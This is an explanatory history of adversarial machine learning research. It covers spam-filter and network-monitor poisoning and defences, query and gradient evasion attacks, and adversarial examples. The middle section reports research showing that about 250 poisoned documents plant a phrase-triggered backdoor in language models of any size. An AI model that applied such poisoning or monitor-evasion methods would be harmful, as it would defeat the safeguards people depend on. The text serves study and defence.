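A dictionary email damages the filter's judgement of almost all mail, so any set of test messages will reveal the damage. A focused email is harder for RONI to detect because the attack targets a single future message and may have no visible effect on the test set. Even when the attacker had guessed every word of the target, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack emails. A larger test set would help only if it happened to include mail similar to the target.

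The defence also had drawbacks when nobody was attacking. It wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages from the training data, and the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%. But the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long, although Tygar and his colleagues had not tried to make the program fast. They also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which can look harmful simply because they are unfamiliar. Since RONI uses old mail to assess new mail, it needs a stock of clean messages to start with.

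Despite these drawbacks, Mason thought RONI might be worth building into the filter. Amedee Van Gasse (2008), replying under *interesting paper*, said he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

In 2008 the group had also tried a less demanding defence. Dictionary attacks raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the group let the filter reset its two thresholds based on the scores it was currently giving. No legitimate mail was marked as spam, but nearly all spam was marked "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

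### Tilting a network monitor

RONI works only if the attacker's contributions arrive as separate items that a defender can throw away. It doesn't work for a monitor that measures the total traffic on each link of a network, because the attacker's traffic is mixed with everyone else's. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied such a monitor using data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes and 144 routes between them (counting each node's route to itself).

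The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. If traffic on two links rises and falls together, a plot of one against the other forms a long, thin cloud, and PCA picks out the cloud's long axis. Abilene had many more links than two, but four such directions captured most of the variation. The monitor treats the space spanned by these directions as normal. It splits each new measurement y into a part y_n that lies in this space and a remainder y_a, and raises an alarm if

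‖y_a‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold set from the training data. The monitor is meant to catch denial-of-service floods, among other things.

An attacker planning such a flood can first send extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the monitor is training. If the amount of chaff varies a lot, the route accounts for more of the network's variation, and PCA tilts one of its directions towards that route. Much of the flood then lies within the space that the monitor treats as normal, so the remainder is small and may not trigger the alarm.

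Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. One knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random times. Another sees the traffic on the link where it enters the network, and adds chaff only when this link is busier than usual:

c = (max{0, y − α})^θ

where y is the link's current traffic, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. This makes the peaks higher and so increases the variation efficiently. The third attacker, an unrealistic one included to find the limits of the method, sees the whole network and knows its future traffic. Even this attacker did best by adding chaff only along the route of the planned flood.

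Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker who saw only one link added enough chaff to raise average link traffic by 10%, it missed 28%. These figures are averages over every route and every five-minute interval of a week, and an attacker who failed could try again. Against the attacker who saw all the traffic, the monitor missed 38% with the same amount of chaff. When the one-link attacker added 20% chaff, the monitor did little better than guessing.

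A sudden rise of 10% or more might attract attention, so the group also tested a slower method, which they called boiling-frog poisoning after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. The monitor retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged as an anomaly. The attacker started with a little chaff and added more each week. Each week's monitor had learned from slightly poisoned data, so it accepted the slightly larger amount that followed. When the chaff raised traffic on the attacked links by 5% from week to week, the monitor missed half of all floods after three weeks and rejected only about 5% of the chaff. An attacker with only one week needed to raise traffic by about 18% for the same result. The monitor kept no data older than a week, so unlike the sphere detector, it had no large body of earlier data to limit how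 far the chaff could shift it.

The boiling-frog tests used simulated traffic because the PCA monitor did not work consistently from week to week on the real six-month record, even without an attacker. The simulation was meant to be an easy case for the monitor, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. But the inconsistency on real traffic suggests that a network operator would have had trouble with this monitor anyway.

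Their defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the monitor measures variation. PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. For the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 it is about 1.6, but if the 12 becomes 100 it jumps to about 40. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the numbers' distances from their own median. It is 1 for both lists. An attacker has to control half of the data to push this measure as far as he likes, and no such measure can require a larger share.

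There is no quick exact way to find the directions in which this measure is largest, so ANTIDOTE uses an existing approximate method, PCA-GRID. It also locates the centre of the data with a kind of median instead of the average, and sets the alarm threshold from medians, using a formula that allows for more extreme values than the usual bell curve does.

With no poisoning, ANTIDOTE and the original monitor performed about equally well. Nelson reported that with 10% chaff, the original's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's barely changed. Rubinstein and colleagues reported that ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes and rejected more of the poisoned data before retraining. ANTIDOTE was therefore more robust with little loss of accuracy, although the group had warned in 2010 that protecting a learner from the worst case usually makes it less accurate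 on average.

### From support vector machines to language models

SpamBayes scores words one at a time, so the group could work out the best attack on it by reasoning, which is much harder for most learners. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Battista Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a more sophisticated classifier, the support vector machine. It is trained to find the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, and only the examples closest to the boundary determine where it lies. Biggio and his colleagues calculated how moving an attack point slightly would change the classifier's error on separate test data, moved the point in the direction that increased the error most, and repeated this until the error stopped growing. With this method, a computer could design the poisoned data, provided the attacker knew enough about the learner.

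They argued that attackers can rarely change a training database directly but can often add to it, for example when a security company collects malware samples from the web. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which gives attackers a much bigger opportunity of this kind, since almost anyone can publish a web page.

In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. The backdoor made a model produce nonsense whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but it needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents were about 0.00016%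 of its training text.

This differs so much from the 9% limit, and even from the 1% that disabled SpamBayes, because the attacks have different aims. To raise a learner's error rate on ordinary inputs, the attacker has to outweigh the honest data about those inputs, so the amount of poison must grow with the training set. A backdoor responds to a phrase that honest text almost never contains, so the attacker has little honest data to outweigh. The SpamBayes formula has the same property. If no other email contains a certain word, 101 attack emails containing it give it a score of 0.995, whether the inbox holds ten thousand messages or ten million.

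Collecting more data therefore does little to protect against attacks of this kind, and a low percentage of poisoned data is no reassurance. A defence like RONI would probably miss the poisoned documents for the same reason it missed focused attacks, since a test set of ordinary text would not contain the phrase.

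## Evading a trained classifier, from query strategies to adversarial examples

Evasion, the usual tactic of spammers, requires finding changes that will get a message past the filter. At a 2004 spam conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming described how a spammer could use a second learning filter, with feedback from the target filter, to find words that make the target more likely to accept a message.

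In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated evasion as a game that penalizes the spammer for every change to a message and the filter's owner for every error. They worked out which changes would get a message past an ordinary filter at the lowest total penalty, then built a modified filter that catches messages altered in this way.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many queries, or test inputs, an attacker needs to find the input that passes a classifier with the least change. A spammer can query a filter by opening an account with a public email service and sending it test messages. Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Their attacker finds a point where the label changes, measures the weights by searching along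 one feature at a time, and can then calculate the smallest change needed.

### Finding a cheap input without mapping the boundary

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the attacker can skip the measuring. Let a be the input that the attacker would most like to send, and which the classifier blocks. Sending x instead costs

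A(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − a_d|, summed over the D features

where c_d is the cost of changing feature d by one unit. For a spammer, the link to the shop would have a high c_d. The minimal adversarial cost, MAC, is the lowest cost of any input that passes (strictly, the greatest lower bound). The attacker's aim is to find, with few queries, a passing input x for which

A(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · MAC

With ε = 0.1, the attacker accepts paying up to 10% more than necessary.

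The method works for convex-inducing classifiers, which split the inputs into two sets, at least one of them convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both sets are convex for a linear classifier, and the set of inputs that pass is convex for the sphere detector and the PCA network monitor.

Suppose first that the blocked set is convex. The inputs that cost at most C form an ℓ1 ball around a, which in two dimensions is a diamond. At each corner, one feature has been raised or lowered as far as C allows, so there are 2D corners. Every other input of cost C is a weighted average of corners. For example, if both features cost 1 per unit and C is 4, raising one feature by 1 and the other by 3 gives a point three quarters of the way from one corner to the next. If the classifier blocks both corners, it also blocks this point, because the blocked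 set is convex.

So if the classifier blocks all 2D corners, it blocks the whole ball, and no input of cost C or less can pass. If any corner passes, the attacker has a passing input of cost C. Either way, the attacker learns whether the minimal cost is above C.

Suppose the attacker knows that the lowest cost of evasion lies between 1 and 16. The best first test is at 4, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If all the corners fail, the range becomes 4 to 16 and the next test is at 8. If one passes, the range becomes 1 to 4 and the next test is at 2. After five rounds, the upper end is only about 9% above the lower end, which satisfies ε = 0.1. With 100 features there are 200 corners to test per round, so the attacker needs at most 1,000 queries.

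The attacker still knows very little about the rest of the boundary. Mapping a general convex boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, but the attacker needs only one input that is close enough to a. The input found this way differs from a in a single feature, which is geometrically convenient but rarely possible in an email.

Nelson and colleagues also gave a method that does better when the attacker wants high precision. It makes several halvings along one direction before it checks the others, and each round either shrinks the range a lot or rules out at least one direction. If L is the number of halvings, it needs at most

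L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) · 2D

queries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example, this guarantee is worse than 1,000. But for a result within 1% of the minimum, the attacker needs nine halvings, which take up to 1,800 queries by the simple method and at most 1,409 by the other. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, here 100.

If the passing set is convex instead, testing corners is not enough, because the diamond can touch the passing set along a side while all its corners are blocked. Nelson and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm that takes a random walk inside the passing set, averages the points it visits, and cuts away the side farther from the diamond's center. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is efficient in complexity theory but means around ten billion queries for 100 features.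 Both anomaly detectors from the Berkeley group's poisoning work belong to this harder case.

The measure of cost matters as well. If the attacker's cost is ordinary straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, any method needs, in the worst case, at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10³⁷. If the cost is the largest change to any one feature, even getting within a factor of two can take exponentially many queries. Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly use these two distances. The proofs don't make image classifiers safe, however, because they concern the worst classifier in the family and an attacker who can only send queries and insists on a nearly optimal result.

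In 2011 Joseph and colleagues in the Berkeley group acknowledged such gaps. A spammer cannot submit a list of feature values, they pointed out. He has to write an email that produces those values, and there may be no such email. A text filter may also use hundreds of thousands of words as features, so even a number of queries proportional to D is too many. But a real attacker can stop at the first input with a low enough adversarial cost, however far it is from the minimum. They therefore thought it more useful to ask how far an attacker can reduce that cost with a fixed number of queries. They still knew of no proven defence against evasion.

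### Two groups find the same attack

By 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which have curved, complicated boundaries, would be harder to evade. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of the malicious files in their most aggressive attack got past its nonlinear version. Biggio and Roli later explained that this attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one.

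A better attack uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the classifier's score fastest. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona, Nelson, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (2013) followed the gradient step by step to evade nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Attackers who did not know the exact classifier could train a substitute on similar data and attack that, and the resulting inputs usually fooled the original too. Šrndić and Laskov then used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

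Christian Szegedy and colleagues found nearly the same thing by accident in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would make a network label an image differently. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If a linear classifier has weights w_d and an attacker moves every feature by η in the direction that pushes the score toward an error, the score changes by η · Σ |w_d|. An image has many thousands of pixels, so changes to each pixel that are too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

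The two approaches posed the problem differently. In the notation that Biggio and Roli later used, they are

- security: maximise f_wrong(x′) − f_true(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max
- deep learning: minimise d(x, x′), subject to the label of x′ being different from that of x

Here f_wrong and f_true are the scores for the strongest wrong label and the true one, and d is the size of the change. Biggio and Roli considered the first formulation better for testing security, since an attacker who may change an input by a certain amount has no reason to stop just across the boundary. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later used such high-confidence attacks to break defences that had withstood minimal changes. Not all the security researchers had posed the problem the first way, since the minimal adversarial cost of Lowd, Meek and the Berkeley group is a smallest distance, like Szegedy's.

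The table gives the usual assumptions, to which there are exceptions on both sides.

| | Security research | Deep-learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A spammer, intruder or malware author | Often nobody in particular |
| Permitted change | Anything that keeps the message or program useful, at a cost | A small change to a given image, such as 8 steps out of 255 per pixel |
| Access | Queries, or partial knowledge of the classifier | Often everything, including gradients |
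| Success | A harmful input passes cheaply, after few queries | The classifier mislabels many test images |

### When the field began, and what deep learning added

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, because the altered spam messages studied by Dalvi and by Lowd and Meek were already adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They add that deep-learning researchers rediscovered substitute classifiers and step-by-step gradient attacks. Some of the earlier work was their own, so they had a stake in this history, but the dates support them. Still, none of the spam research had led people to expect that an invisible change could make a good image classifier fail.

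Deep learning also made attacks easy to produce in bulk, because attackers can use the same gradients that train a network. Researchers could test a defence on thousands of images and compare results. They found that adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, so an attacker may not need access to the target. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation, a defence that made gradients less useful to an attacker, but within a year attacks through substitute networks had broken it.

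Adversarial training lasted better. The defender trains the network on the worst small changes that an attack can find:

minimise over w: Σ max ℓ(f_w(x′), y), where the maximum is over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

Here w is the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss and r is the largest permitted change. Dalvi and colleagues had also trained against simulated attacks, but Biggio and Roli credit Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018) with the first version for deep networks that held up against many different attacks. This training still doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a stronger attack may find an x′ with a higher loss.

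Certified defences do offer one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random noise to many copies of an input and let the classifier vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's true share of the vote is at least p, which must be more than half, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is about 1.16, measured as straight-line distance. The organisers of the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop had asked for guarantees of this kind, and the Berkeley group had suggested randomisation as early as 2006. But the certificate covers only changes up to that length, and a spammer who rewrites a whole message goes far beyond it.

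### Who would make such tiny changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that papers on defences against small changes presented the defences as security without naming a plausible attacker. They cited about 70 papers that treated robustness to restricted changes as security. One of their counterexamples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade software that recognises the broadcast. The viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border, and some pirates film a television screen, so a defence against invisible changes doesn't stop them.

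Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they may submit, from changes that no one can detect to any input at all. They asked researchers to give at least one convincing real example for whatever attacker rules they study. They exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, and described their scheme as an extension of the Berkeley group's account of exploratory attacks.

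In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made a related criticism in the title of a position paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They had looked for such attackers with help from industry and could not identify one, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, since victims may not notice a successful evasion or may not disclose it. But there are also practical reasons to doubt that attackers use gradients against network monitoring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it either, and that they can't change traffic features freely because the features depend on one another. The Berkeley group's method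 needs no gradients, but it wouldn't work without queries.

An attacker without gradients can still search for changes that evade a classifier, since gradients mainly help direct the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese's objection by modelling an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

The main reply to Gilmer is that small changes cleanly test worst-case behaviour, whether or not anyone would use them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues listed defence against real attackers as only one of the reasons to study robustness. They noted that tiny changes can reduce a classifier that outperforms people to random guessing, which suggests that it decides very differently from a person. Robustness therefore measures progress that ordinary accuracy does not capture.

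Gilmer and colleagues did not object to research done for such reasons, but they criticized papers that claimed to improve security. If an attacker can make any small change, a classifier that fails on small changes is insecure, but one that withstands them may still fail on large changes. Where the attacker can't make every small change, as in network traffic, even a failure on small changes may not matter.

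### The 2022 Dagstuhl seminar

In July 2022 Biggio, Carlini, Laskov and Konrad Rieck ran a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl that brought the two lines of research together. Biggio and Laskov came from the security side, while Carlini was best known for breaking defences of neural networks. Five of the six people who wrote the paper on real attackers also took part.

One working group, which included Laskov, Carlini and researchers from Facebook and NortonLifeLock, discussed how to measure how difficult an attack is. They argued that in many practical settings, whether an attacker who can only send queries can succeed within a set number of them matters more than whether one with full access can succeed. The group agreed that the average or median number of queries would be a useful measure in most cases, according to the report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues in *Security of Machine Learning*.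 Lowd and Meek had used a similar measure in 2005. The group also listed as an open question whether anyone could prove a minimum number of queries. The Berkeley group had proved one in 2010 for convex-inducing classifiers, but neural networks are not generally convex-inducing.

Another working group complained that researchers kept attacking the same image collections and neglected areas such as finance, where attackers may have more to gain. Kathrin Grosse, then at the University of Cagliari, presented interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. The results included real cases of evasion and poisoning, although neither seemed frequent.

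### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even the simplified problem remains largely unsolved. After a decade of work, researchers still cannot reliably make image classifiers withstand small, precisely limited changes, and many tests of new defences lack rigour.

Their main worry is almost the opposite of Gilmer's. Researchers have moved from artificial problems to general-purpose models that people use and attack, but the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier has one task and a known right answer for each test image, whereas a general-purpose model has neither. Attacks on language models' safeguards are especially hard to study, because "harmful answer" has no exact definition and the attacker may write anything. Gradients are also less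 useful for text, since a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Companies often update their models without saying so, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

Rando and colleagues do not want researchers to ignore real systems. They recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding, and that those seeking understanding return to small, exactly defined problems. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they attribute this to progress against typical attacks and think resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved.
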